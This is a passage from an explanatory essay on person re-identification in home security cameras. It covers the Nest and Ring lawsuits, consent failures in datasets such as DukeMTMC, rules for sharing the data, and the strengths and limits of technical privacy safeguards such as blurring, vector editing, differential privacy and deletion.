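The second argument is serious because Illinois and Texas chose to pass biometric laws, and a court may hesitate to give Virginians similar protection through older statutes. But a legislature that decided not to write a special biometric rule may not have intended to remove general privacy claims.

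The cases against Google concern Nest's familiar face detection. Eight Virginia residents filed *Fennessy v. Google* on 29 June in northern California. Barbara Trevino, a Californian who walks past Nest cameras in her neighbourhood, sued on 1 July, relying partly on the right to privacy in the state's constitution. Baird Holm also lists *Morgan v. Google*, from 9 July. *Miller v. Google* followed on 17 July. The *Miller* complaint alleges that Google analyses every face in view, including children's, and doesn't disclose how long it keeps the unfamiliar ones (Levine, 2026, *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*).

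On 4 September, Judge Edward Davila combined the Fennessy, Trevino and Miller cases as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs had until 19 October to file a joint complaint, and Google's response was due on 1 December. As of early November, no court had found either company liable or allowed any of the cases to go ahead as a class action, according to SmarterArticles.

Google's help page describes its feature's absence from Illinois as a precaution in response to state legislation, and Ring withholds its feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec. *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* presents the restrictions as evidence that Ring could protect people everywhere but chooses not to. The companies can answer that avoiding one state's law isn't an admission that they broke another's. *Sigwalt* also overstates the restrictions when it describes these places as having banned such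 face recognition, since Illinois and Texas allow it with consent.

In practice, the consent rule has worked much like a ban on these doorbell features. BIPA permits recognising a courier who has signed a release, but neither company has found a way to collect releases from everyone who walks up to a door. The rule therefore protects couriers in Illinois without requiring them to do anything.

Even if the plaintiffs won, much of re-ID would be unaffected, because their claims are about faceprints. A product that linked visitors only by coat and build could still be sold in Illinois today.

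## Did the people in re-identification datasets agree, and how should such data be shared?

The plaintiffs suing Ring and Google object to being recognised by finished products. Re-ID products also depend on pictures of other people, which engineers used to train and test the networks. Ang, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Pairwise Reverse Attention for Camera Performance Imbalance in Person Re-Identification* that most existing re-ID datasets show people who didn't know they were being recorded and hadn't consented to it.

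Two of the most widely used datasets, Market-1501 and DukeMTMC, come from university campuses, according to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025). Market-1501 is still a standard test. Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC in 2019, and because of the investigation and press coverage, much more is on record about how researchers made and used it than about Market-1501.

### What happened at Duke

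In March 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed about 2,000 people on campus, mostly students walking between classes. Eight cameras each recorded 85 minutes of video, and the researchers published the data in 2016. Harvey (2021) points out in *Duke MTMC Dataset* that the footage includes students entering the university chapel.

According to a Duke vice president quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), the university's ethics board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Duke took the site down on 25 April 2019, after media reports prompted an investigation.

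Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, apologised in a letter to the newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He had believed he was following the board's guidelines. His team had put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased. "Nobody did," he wrote. The lack of requests is weak evidence of agreement, because some people may not have noticed the posters, and those who did could hardly have guessed who would later download the footage.

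Two Chinese military academies tested software on the Duke data, as did the companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. Of the research citations that Harvey and a colleague verified, 143 (47.8%) came from China and 57 from the United States. These are research papers, so they don't show that any particular surveillance product was built with the data, but the university can't rule it out. Its vice president told The Duke Chronicle, "We have no way of knowing how it was used".

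### Use after the withdrawal

After the withdrawal, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, couldn't find the original videos anywhere, but two derived datasets containing the original images were still available. One reason is that derived datasets are easy to make. Someone used the original bounding boxes to crop out pictures of single people, which gave the re-ID community a smaller, more convenient version called DukeMTMC-reID. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, software could do this without any manual work.

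They also examined a 20% sample of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or its derivatives. In this sample, papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, used the data 73 times. If the sample is representative, that means roughly 365 uses in all. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers that had used the data since June 2019.

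Researchers have continued to use the Duke data. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) tests its method on three Duke-derived datasets and notes that their creators abandoned them over privacy concerns. In May 2026, *DPM++* reported results on two of them. In November, *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) used DukeMTMC-reID and called it one of three "widely used" datasets. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, has a page titled *Duke MTMC Dataset* that offers a copy of only 162 MB, and its licence field is empty.

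Researchers have a practical reason to keep using an old dataset, because it lets them compare a new method with earlier ones. Zhou and Chen's comparison includes more than ten earlier methods, all scored on the same three datasets. But they would still have had Market-1501 and MSMT17 without the Duke data, so dropping it would have weakened the comparison only slightly.

A better argument for keeping a withdrawn dataset is that outsiders may need to examine it for bias or find out who is in it if products rely on networks trained with it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between withdrawal and archiving. An archive that lets approved researchers inspect the data would meet this need without a public download.

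Some researchers may not know that a dataset has been withdrawn. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) explains that there is no standard process for withdrawing one, and that creators often remove a dataset without saying why or telling people to stop using it. Duke's site just disappeared, and Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper. A warning on every page that offers a copy would at least reach people who would stop using the dataset if they knew.

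### Unknown consent in a current product

A company can also use a re-ID network without ever handling the pictures that trained it. NVIDIA's *ReIdentificationNet* is a model card, a document that describes a trained network to potential users. The network computes appearance vectors for identifying people in different scenes. The card includes these answers about its training data:

| Question | NVIDIA's answer |
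|---|---|
| Did people consent to the use of their personal information? | Unknown |
| Is there a mechanism for people to access or delete their data? | No |
| Can the data be corrected or removed on request? | No, "not possible with externally-sourced data" |
| Was the data limited to what was required? | Not known |
| Does the labelling comply with privacy laws? | Yes |

The card lists Liang Zheng's lab at the Australian National University as the collector. Zheng was lead author on the paper that introduced Market-1501, so the pictures probably come from that dataset or a related one.

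NVIDIA deserves some credit for publishing these answers, because a buyer of a finished camera rarely sees anything like them. But they still leave people in the training data with no one to turn to. NVIDIA refers to an outside source, the camera maker has only the network, and the homeowner has never heard of the dataset. The card also makes the strong claim that nobody can generate or reverse-engineer personal information from the model, even though Gao and colleagues could often tell whether a picture had been used to train a re-ID network.

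### Asking people first

Several teams have collected re-ID data with consent. Ang and colleagues built a phone app for their dataset, NTU-Outdoor-38, which was recorded by 38 surveillance cameras on lamp-posts. Participants used the app to give consent, describe their appearance, upload a reference photo and log their location during the recording. The researchers used the location logs to know when to look for each participant. They labelled only pictures of people who had agreed, and discarded those of other pedestrians.

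The resulting dataset has 549 people, just over a third as many as Market-1501. Getting consent also meant collecting more personal data at first, because the team needed photos and locations to tell participants from everyone else. A project that works this way should delete the location logs once labelling is finished.

*MEVID* (Davila, Du and colleagues, 2022) used video of hired actors, who had signed consent forms approved by an ethics board. An earlier project had filmed 176 of them over three weeks in a rented facility with controlled access, so no strangers could walk into view. Each actor was photographed from the front and back in each outfit, holding a card with the number of their GPS logger. Annotators used these photos to link 158 people across nine dates and 598 outfits.

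Hiring actors and renting a site is expensive, but actors can check in for a photo every morning, which makes it easy to label them correctly after they change clothes. This is usually very hard with passers-by. For long-term re-ID, consent can therefore improve the data as well as limit its size.

The participants in CHIRLA, the seven-month office dataset, agreed to the public release of video showing their faces and bodies. The University of Alicante's ethics committee approved the protocol. Each person keeps one ID throughout, and the file names give the date and time to the second. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues filmed at their own research group's premises, so anyone could compare the faces with photos of people who work there. Their licence wording is also confusing, because they chose CC BY, a standard licence that permits commercial use, but say that the data is for academic use only.

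Ha, Jiang and colleagues (2025) relied partly on public notices for MP-ReID, a dataset of 1,930 people filmed by 14 cameras on the ground and on a drone. They write in *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* that people entering the filming zones were told about the study and gave explicit consent. The ground cameras recorded for only an hour, so asking that many people individually would have been very difficult. European regulators would probably not accept the consent as valid if it consisted of walking past a notice. The team obscured every face before release and permanently deleted the original footage.

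For RekaDaily-10k, the AI company Reka pays people to record daily life in their own homes and workplaces, using phones they hold or wear on their heads. The unedited version contains 397,171 videos totaling 7,834 hours, according to the latest count on its download page.

| Dataset | Who agreed | What the team removed | What still links a person's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-Outdoor-38 | 549 participants, through an app | Pictures of other pedestrians | Person IDs and 40 appearance attributes |
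| MEVID | Hired actors | People too small or too crowded together to label reliably | IDs across dates and outfits |
| CHIRLA | 22 participants | Labels on people who couldn't be identified well enough | IDs across seven months, with dated files |
| MP-ReID | People entering marked zones, according to the team | Faces and original footage | IDs across 14 cameras |
| RekaDaily-10k | Paid camera wearers | Location, device and time data stored in the video files | A coded ID for each wearer |

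The consent sections of the first four papers don't explain how someone could withdraw. Reka gives an email address and promises to remove anything that shouldn't be there, but removing a video from its page won't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The page recorded 256,819 downloads in one month, though some people may have downloaded more than once, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets recipients pass the videos on and use them commercially.

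*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) tells researchers to ask whether consent was "fully informed, voluntary, and revocable". Few publicly downloadable datasets could meet the last condition. An honest consent form would give a deadline for complete withdrawal and explain that, after that date, the team can remove participants only from its own copy and from future versions.

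### Visitors to a participant's home

Someone who joins a study can't agree on behalf of their flatmate or a friend who comes for dinner. Reka instructs its camera wearers to get the agreement of the other adults present or keep them out of the picture. The rule is sensible, but the wearer is paid to record, and a guest may find it awkward to refuse a host. The rule also covers only adults, so it leaves open who decides for a visiting child.

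A guest who regrets agreeing would have trouble finding the video. Reka provides a thumbnail of each one, but looking at them all for one second each would take about 110 hours, and the guest may not appear in the thumbnail. The guest also can't search for the evening of the visit, because Reka has removed the times and locations to protect people. The company should therefore give every guest a reference number for the recording before they leave the house.

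A fixed camera needs a different consent procedure from a portable one because it keeps recording when nobody is holding or wearing it. The safest default is to keep it off during visits until everyone has agreed. Residents should consent separately and in private, so that one member of the household can't volunteer the others. Asking couriers for consent is unrealistic, so researchers should point the camera away from the door or delete any footage of them.

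The team has to remove the whole visit, because deleting only the visitor's face or bounding box may not hide that someone came. The recording could still show the resident opening the door, stepping back and then sitting opposite an empty chair for two hours.

### Publishing something other than video

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by releasing measurements instead of pictures. The SPHERE Challenge dataset, which Twomey and colleagues released in 2016, came from a test house in Bristol with cameras in the living room, kitchen and hallway. They withheld the video to keep participants anonymous and instead published the coordinates of bounding boxes and of each person's centre, alongside data from a wristband and motion sensors. Other teams could use these to recognise activities without seeing anyone's face or belongings.

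*Ampe-DB* (2026), a dataset of people playing a Ghanaian clapping and jumping game, also treats pose data (the positions of joints) as less of a privacy risk than video and sound. This is reasonable for a game that participants played for the recording. Box coordinates from someone's home are more sensitive because they can show when the person sleeps or goes out.

Derived data protects people much less if researchers publish it with the video. The *Aria Everyday Activities Dataset* (2024), from researchers at Meta, contains 143 recordings by people wearing sensor glasses in five indoor locations where everyone had consented. The team blurred every face by hand and left out recordings that failed its checks. But it also released the wearers' exact paths through the rooms, their gaze direction and transcripts of their speech. A friend could recognise someone from a conversation even with every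 face blurred. The wearers were improvising from scripts, so this is less worrying than it would be in a recording of ordinary life.

### What sharing rules can prevent

Ethics review can stop a bad plan before anyone is filmed. It did little at Duke, because the researchers departed from the plan the board had approved and nobody noticed for years. Peng and colleagues consider ethics boards a poor fit for research on datasets and advise against relying on them alone. A board could ask to see the finished files before release, which would have revealed that the Duke footage was filmed outdoors.

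**Access agreements** require recipients to identify themselves and accept conditions. Ha and colleagues require a signed agreement that rules out commercial use. Most practically useful, the team gets a list of who has the data and can contact them if a participant withdraws. Duke had no such list. For riskier data, Peng and colleagues suggest deciding on requests case by case, which takes staff time but lets the team turn down a surveillance company before it has a copy.

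Data-use agreements often fail when someone uses the data to make a new dataset or train a network. MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset that Microsoft withdrew in 2019, was restricted to non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories with networks trained on it, and only three kept that restriction. DukeMTMC's licence also prohibited commercial use, but this didn't rule out use by a military academy. An agreement should therefore explicitly cover networks and derived data, and name the forbidden uses.

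**A ban on identification** rules out one important use of the data. *Ampe-DB* restricts re-identification of participants, biometric identification, surveillance and profiling. *How Private is Private?* (2026), which compares ways of disguising faces, also says that its materials are not for identifying individuals. The study uses a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M and acknowledges that the people in that dataset didn't individually consent. A ban gives the team that shares the data grounds to act against a recipient who breaks it, if the team finds out. It doesn't bind someone who gets a copy elsewhere and never agreed to the terms.

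**New IDs for each session** prevent anyone from linking a person's sessions just by matching ID numbers. If CHIRLA had used them, outsiders couldn't have followed its participants across seven months so easily, but they also couldn't have measured re-ID across days. The protection is weak in a small household. If one resident's box at the kitchen door is always about 0.62 of the picture's height and the other's is about 0.54, anyone can use height to match the two residents across sessions, whatever their ID numbers are.

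**Withholding vectors** stops recipients from comparing them directly with another camera system's gallery, but only if the pictures are withheld too. Recipients who have the pictures can compute the vectors themselves in minutes.

**An expiry date** requires recipients to delete their copies after, say, three years. If they comply, the data won't remain on forgotten university servers. But if 200 groups have a copy and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it completely, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 20 groups, it is 82%. Limiting the number of copies is therefore more effective than setting a strict deadline. Neither measure removes what a network has already learned from the pictures.

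**Synthetic data** made with computer graphics avoids filming anyone. *Data-Driven but Privacy-Conscious* (2023) notes that its labels are perfect, because the software records who is in each picture, but that networks trained only on it do worse on real scenes. A generator trained on photos of real people still raises the question of consent. Researchers could train mostly on synthetic people and test on a small set of real people who have consented. In *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images*, Zhang, Ye and Yang (2022) propose a compromise, which is to disguise real pictures so that re-ID still works and authorised users can recover the originals.

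### A release decision for ten homes

Suppose a university team has filmed ten homes for two weeks, with a camera in each hallway and kitchen. The 23 adult residents wore wristbands with motion sensors. The team wants other researchers to test whether trackers keep the right ID when people pass behind each other, and some of those researchers also want to study recognition across days.

These purposes need different data. For the first, the team can publish a ten-minute excerpt from each home, showing only residents who agreed to public release. For the second, it can share more data with up to 20 research groups under a signed agreement.

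| Field | Public file | Under agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Video | No | No, but groups can send software for the team to run |
| Time | Seconds from the start of the excerpt | Time of day and day number, without the date |
| Room | Camera 1 or 2 | Hallway or kitchen |
| Bounding boxes | Yes | Yes |
| Track numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Person IDs | New in each excerpt | One per resident for the two weeks, with separate consent |
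| Appearance vectors | No | No |
| Wristband data | No | Yes, with separate consent |
| Visitors | None | None, with the whole visit removed |
| Home | A random number | A different random number |
| Names, addresses and consent forms | No | No |

The public file contains only one excerpt per home because someone could use the box heights to link several excerpts from the same home. It totals 100 minutes, which is enough to compare trackers that use only position. It can't be used to test recognition by appearance, but the team should accept that loss because publishing the pictures would permanently expose the residents' faces and homes.

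The shared file still reveals two weeks of someone's routine. The team removes the dates so that a recipient can't easily match an absence to a holiday photo online, but a neighbour who knows that the family took part might recognise them from their habits. This is why the residents need to see an example of their own log before they consent, and why the agreement forbids recipients from identifying them or passing the data on. The shared file and the public excerpts use different home numbers so that nobody can join them by number. A recipient could probably still match an excerpt to the full log by comparing the box coordinates, so the team should take the excerpts from recordings that it leaves out of the shared file.

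Running other people's software on the video takes the most work, because someone has to check that the results contain only scores and not pictures or vectors. If the team can't do that work, it should leave this option out and not send the video instead.

The team stores the list that links names to IDs separately until the withdrawal period ends, so it can find a participant's data. Suppose a resident withdraws after six months. The team deletes her video, removes her whole household from the next version of both files, and asks the groups that received the shared file to delete the old version and confirm in writing. It can't recall copies of the public file this way, so the consent form told her at the start that those ten minutes could never be fully recalled.

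## Which technical safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The release plan for the ten homes protects residents mostly by leaving data out. A product that recognises visitors can't leave out as much, because it needs data to match them against. Engineers have therefore tried changing the picture, the vector, the network or the storage so that a camera stays useful but reveals less.

Each of these safeguards protects against some observers but not others. Blurring the gardener's face may stop a hacker from recognising them, but the householder can still tell from the footage how long the gardener worked.

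### Blurring faces

A camera can blur faces before storing a picture. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues tested six re-ID networks on surveillance pictures with and without blurring. Blurring lowered average mAP (mean average precision) by 1.4 percentage points, or by 0.6 points when they also trained the networks on blurred pictures. On Market-1501, the most accurate network scored 94.1% on the original pictures and 94.0% on blurred ones after this retraining. Blacking out the face gave 93.8%.

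Blurring the faces in a dataset doesn't make it much less useful for research, which Dietlmeier and colleagues present as good news. It also means that blurring hardly helps someone who doesn't want a camera to follow them. Some faces were also left unblurred, because the face detector missed about one in ten on Market-1501.

Hiding faces reduces re-identification accuracy more when people change clothes. But in tests by Metz and colleagues, the more accurate networks generally lost less accuracy than the weaker ones, so this protection may shrink as networks improve. Hiding faces also makes a doorbell camera less useful to its owner, who probably bought it to see who was at the door.

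### Pictures that only the network can read

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *PixelFade*, turn the whole picture into what looks like random noise, while their re-ID network still recognises the person. For an original picture x, they look for a protected picture p:

minimise ‖p − n‖² subject to ‖f(p) − f(x)‖² ≤ t

Here n is a picture of pure noise, f(x) is the vector that the network computes from x, and t is a small limit, set at 0.03. The protected picture should be as close to noise as possible, but its vector has to stay close to the original picture's vector.

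The software replaces roughly a fifth of the pixels, scattered across the picture, with noise and then checks the vector. If the vector has moved too far, the software adjusts the pixels until the vector is close enough again, then replaces the next fifth. The process takes 100 steps.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who runs many other pictures through the software and trains a network to reverse the effect. The table gives the results on Market-1501. The last column shows how closely the recovered picture matches the original, with 1 meaning they are identical.

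| Protection | Rank-1 accuracy | Similarity of recovered picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – |
| Blur over the whole picture | 67.3% | 0.69 |
| Mosaic over the whole picture | 64.3% | 0.51 |
| Reversible disguise | 89.2% | 0.94 |
| PixelFade | 94.2% | 0.18 |

The reversible disguise is the 2022 method by Zhang, Ye and Yang, a different team. PixelFade protects much better against someone trying to view the stored pictures. It lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points here, but by 5.9 points on MSMT17.

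That accuracy also undermines privacy. When Zhang and colleagues searched the protected pictures using an ordinary photo, the top result was right 95.0% of the time. An operator with one snapshot of the gardener could therefore find the gardener in a gallery of pictures that look like noise. Refining the method could not prevent this, because its formula requires the protected picture to keep the vector that identifies the person. Any safeguard that hides appearance while keeping re-ID accurate will stop outsiders from seeing the gardener but still let the operator follow the gardener from visit to visit.

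An outsider who obtains the re-ID network can do the same and can also try to infer traits from the vectors. In the test, the attacker had access to the protection software but not to the network inside it.

PixelFade is also slow. A camera that reports ten times a second would need about 1,000 steps a second for each person in view. The owner can't watch the result, and if the camera also keeps ordinary video for the owner, a thief can steal that instead.

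### Sensors that record less

Each pixel in an event camera records only changes in brightness, so the camera outputs a stream of positions and times instead of pictures. Ahmad, Morerio and Del Bue (2023) point out in *Person Re-Identification without Identification via Event Anonymization* that neural networks can now rebuild detailed greyscale pictures from this stream, which many engineers had considered private by design.

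One safeguard for event cameras is a small network that scrambles the events before anything else uses them. Its developers trained it to distort images rebuilt from the events while preserving enough structure for re-ID, and they report only a small drop in matching accuracy. To test it on real event data, they recorded 33 people walking past four cameras, for about four seconds each time. That is too little data to show how the method would perform in a home over several weeks.

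Ahmad and colleagues aim to stop an attacker who knows a person's name, has a photo of them and breaks into a camera network to find them, while still letting the surveillance system match people. An earlier method encrypted the events instead, but the operator has to decrypt them before use, so it protects data only in transit and in storage.

Other researchers have designed lenses that distort the picture before it reaches the sensor. Unlike with software safeguards, the hidden detail never becomes data, so a later update can't restore it. But the designers choose a distortion that still lets the software perform its task, and if that task is re-ID, the image must still contain enough information to recognize people.

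Silhouettes and depth images leave out the face and the colour of clothes but keep height and build. Over several seconds they also show how someone walks. That could be enough to tell apart two partners of clearly different heights. Sensors that record only these images are therefore better at sparing people embarrassment than at keeping their routines private. They also give the owner little to show the police after a burglary.

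### Taking identity or traits out of a vector

A company can also edit the vector after the network has computed it. George and colleagues developed a way to remove identity from the vectors of general-purpose networks such as CLIP. They average the vectors of each person in a training set and find the directions in which these averages differ most. They then delete those directions from every new vector:

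z′ = (I − UUᵀ)z

Here z is the original vector, the columns of U are the directions to remove, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The method then scales the result to length 1.

For example, the gardener and the courier had the vectors A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0, 1), which differ by (0.8, −0.4). Removing each vector's component in that direction leaves (0.4, 0.8) for both, so no threshold can separate the two people any more.

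The effect is less complete with real vectors. George and colleagues removed 192 of CLIP's 512 directions and measured how often an attacker could still match two face photos of the same person under their strict threshold. With 16 example pictures per person, the rate fell from 14.1% to 2.3% on one set of celebrity photos, but only from 19.8% to 13.0% on another. CLIP kept about 98% of its accuracy in an object-recognition test.

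The mathematical argument for the method covers only attackers who use linear formulas. A small neural network also did badly after the removal, but a more powerful one might do better. The tests used faces, so they don't show whether someone could still match people by their coats.

Removing the wrong directions from body vectors can make identification more accurate. This happened when Metz and colleagues removed the directions along which the vectors varied most, apparently because those directions held a lot of information unrelated to identity. A vendor who says it has "removed dimensions for privacy" therefore needs to show how accurately its system matches people before and after the removal.

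Removing identity suits a product that only searches for objects, but it would defeat the purpose of re-ID. A re-ID vendor might prefer to keep identity and remove a sensitive trait. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) do this for gender or ethnicity in face vectors. They train a transformation against a classifier that predicts the trait, adjusting the transformation until the classifier's output is as uncertain as possible. They then train new attackers from scratch, because another classifier may still detect a trait that the first one no longer can.

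The system still matched 82.4% of true pairs at a setting where the best attacker's accuracy on gender was at most 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best earlier method matched 76.7%. Öztürk and colleagues explain that hiding gender completely means losing some ability to identify people, because if a vector identified someone perfectly, anyone who recognised the person would also know their gender.

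This protection covers only people for whom the attacker has no labelled examples. It could help against a thief with a table of data on strangers, but a former partner already knows the gender of everyone in the house. Removing body mass index from re-ID vectors might reduce accuracy more, since build is one of the main cues left when people change clothes.

### Adding noise, and what differential privacy promises

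Another option is to add random noise to the vectors. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both 0, the results would be equally likely with either dataset, so they would reveal nothing about that person. In practice, δ is a tiny allowance, such as 0.00001, for results that break the limit.

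The usual way to meet the definition is to add normally distributed noise with standard deviation

σ = s × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where s is the sensitivity, the most that a change in one person's data can move the result. Suppose a company publishes how many of its customers had a visitor yesterday. One customer changes the count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.8. If the count is near 10,000, nobody will mind.

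Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CityGuard*, apply the same formula to re-ID vectors. They first shorten any vector that is longer than a limit B, so swapping one person's vector for another's can move the result by at most 2B. They report these results on Market-1501, with δ = 0.00001:

| ε | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No noise | 97.5% |
| 10 | 95.8% |
| 2 | 90.8% |
| 1 | 86.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.3% |

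The reported loss of less than seven points of accuracy at ε = 2, with a formal guarantee, doesn't fit the amount of noise the formula requires. If B is 1, the formula again gives a standard deviation of about 4.8, and this time the noise is added to every number in a vector whose total length is at most 1. With the 256 numbers in the gardener's record, the noise would typically be 78 times as long as the vector. It is hard to see how any search could find the right person with that much noise.

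The definition of differential privacy raises the same doubt. Suppose someone sees one noisy vector and has 750 equally likely candidates, about as many as in the Market-1501 test. With ε = 2, the vector can raise the odds on the gardener by a factor of at most e², or 7.4, apart from the rare cases that δ allows. The gardener's probability would rise from 0.13% to at most about 1%. A system would need far more information than that from its vectors to rank the right person first in 91% of searches.

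One possible explanation is that the experiments used less noise than the guarantee requires. The training procedure periodically re-estimates the sensitivity, and an estimate below the true maximum would lead to too little noise. The usual proof of the noise formula also covers only ε up to 1. The accuracy figures may well be correct, but they are not good evidence that re-ID can be this accurate with that level of privacy.

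Privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases, because someone can average many noisy vectors of the gardener and cancel out much of the noise. For k releases with the same ε, Fu and colleagues calculate the total as

ε_total = kε + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

where δ′ is another small allowance. They give the example of 100 releases at ε = 0.03, which add up to about 4.6. By their own formula, each of those releases would need noise with a standard deviation of about 353 if B is 1. A camera that records a vector ten times a second would use up the 100 releases in ten seconds.

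Differential privacy works well for publishing totals, which should hardly depend on any one person, but a re-ID vector is useful only if it does. Anyone offered "differentially private re-ID" should ask what ε and δ are, how much noise is actually added, and whether the guarantee covers one picture or everything recorded about someone.

### Encrypted and replaceable vectors

Encryption makes a stolen table of vectors unreadable unless the thief also has the key. Normally the system has to decrypt the vectors before comparing them, but Ahmad and colleagues describe a cloud method that matches people on encrypted data and returns the answer unencrypted, so the cloud company doesn't need to see the vectors. Whoever receives the answer still learns, for example, that the person at the door today was also there last Tuesday. Computing on encrypted data is also much slower than computing on unencrypted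 data.

A revocable template is a vector that a company can replace after a theft, much as a bank replaces a stolen card. The rotation that turned (x, y) into (−y, x) in the earlier example could serve as a simple secret key. It leaves all similarities between vectors within the system unchanged, so re-ID loses no accuracy. After a theft, the company chooses a new rotation, and the stolen vectors no longer match the system's new vectors.

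The thief still has the old table, though, which links all of the gardener's earlier sightings. The secret key may not protect traits either. Öztürk and colleagues cite researchers who recovered gender from protected face vectors by comparing them with a small labelled set that had the same protection. An attacker who can run a few known people through the system may therefore be able to infer such traits without the key.

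### Networks and indexes that avoid people

A camera maker that wants to offer only object search can try to stop its software from matching people. Nguyen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the CLIP-based networks that had learned to match people by training on pictures of objects.

Index exclusion is a filter. A detector labels everything in the picture, and the software doesn't store vectors for anything labelled "person", so a search can't return them. Confusion loss changes the network itself. During training it penalises pairs of person pictures whose vectors are too similar:

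L = (1/γ) × ln(1 + Σ e^(γ(sᵢⱼ − m)))

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of two such pictures. The sum includes every pair whose similarity is above the limit m, and γ sets how strongly the most similar pairs count. The network learns to give different vectors to two pictures of the same person, which is nearly the reverse of re-ID training.

The table shows mean average precision.

| Safeguard | People, video clips | Other objects, video clips | People, Market-1501 |
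|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% | 23.5% |
| Index exclusion | 4.4% | 89.0% | 3.7% |
| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% | 0.4% |
| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% | 0.2% |

Index exclusion provides most of the protection against re-identification on the video clips and lowers the score for other objects by less than one point. Adding confusion loss lowers that score by another seven points. On a second video dataset with more people and objects partly hidden, both safeguards together lowered the score for other objects from 63.5% to 51.5%.

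Confusion loss is still worth considering despite its greater drawbacks, because the filter lets a person into the index whenever its detector labels them as something else. Nguyen and colleagues warn that detectors make more mistakes with some groups than others, so the filter could protect those groups least. The filter is also easy to switch off, whereas undoing confusion loss requires a different network.

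The researchers trained with confusion loss for only one pass through the data, because longer training made the network better at matching people again. They also needed labelled pictures of people to teach the network not to match them, which again raises the question of who agreed to be in the training data.

Partial pictures weaken the protection further. With confusion loss alone, searches on CUHK03 scored 0.6% for whole figures, but 3.0% for upper clothing, 4.1% for bags and 6.1% for a small window from the middle of each picture. These are low scores in a test with 700 people, but a household has far fewer. The test didn't include index exclusion, which would have trouble with bags anyway because the product is supposed to find objects like them.

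### Where the data stays, and for how long

The remaining safeguards don't change the vectors but limit who can access them. Processing on the device keeps the vectors out of the company's cloud, so a breach there doesn't expose every customer at once, and the company has no vectors to hand over or reuse. However, the device's computing power limits which systems it can run, and a doorbell couldn't run the one that did best on CHIRLA. A thief who takes the camera may also be able to read its memory, unless the maker has encrypted it.

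Local storage doesn't protect anyone from the camera's owner. A nanny's employer who wants to check her hours can open the app whether the face library is in a data centre or on a device in the house. Local storage may even leave her worse off in one respect, because a company that can't see the library can't delete her profile when she asks or notice that someone is misusing it.

Deleting data sooner limits what anyone, including the owner, can find later. If a camera deletes everything after 30 days, a search for a gardener who comes weekly finds four or five visits. At 180 days, it finds about 26. A retention limit works this way only if a new visit doesn't restart the retention period, as it does for Ring's profiles.

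How much the owner loses depends on the purpose. To group 34 alerts about a lawnmower, a camera needs to keep the vectors for only about an hour, so it could delete them after the visit and still solve the problem Plumerai describes. The owner could no longer ask when the gardener usually comes, which is the use that most affects the gardener.

### Why a new ID isn't enough

A system can also give the gardener a new ID on every visit, much as a research team can assign people new IDs for each session in a dataset. The gardener might then appear as P-0192 in the record for 9 June and P-0207 in the one for 16 June.

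But the reset doesn't keep visits separate if the system has kept the vectors. The gardener's vector was (0.8, 0.6) on 9 June and (0.6, 0.8) a week later. The two vectors have a similarity of 0.96, above the threshold of 0.9, so anyone with the table can link the visits again. They could do this for every visitor at once, months after the reset.

Stored pictures are even riskier than stored vectors, because someone can run them through a better network later. The best CHIRLA scores for matching people across days rose sharply during 2026, so two visits that today's software can't link may be easy to link next year.

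A real reset therefore has to delete the old vectors and pictures, and any list that connects old IDs to new ones. Deletion is simpler than rotating the vectors differently for each visit and then destroying the key, and it is safer because residents who appear in both weeks would give an attacker known examples for working out the rotation.

Even then, the log would show that someone comes every Tuesday at about ten. Storing only "morning" would make the pattern a little less precise, but it wouldn't hide much in a house with one regular Tuesday visitor. It would be better to delete the log entries too, once the owner has seen the alert.

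### Deleting every copy

Deletion has to cover everything the software made from a sighting. If the gardener, now labelled Sam, asks the owner to delete a visit, removing only the video clip and the name leaves much of that data in place.

| What may remain | Why it can survive |
|---|---|
| Vectors on other cameras, a hub or a server | The cameras share a gallery |
| An averaged vector | It mixes this visit with others |
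| The event log | It keeps links that the software has already made |
| Captions and daily summaries | Some systems store descriptions as text |
| Phone alerts and exported clips | They are outside the camera system |
| Backups | Restoring one brings the record back |
| A network trained on the pictures | It can retain traces of them |

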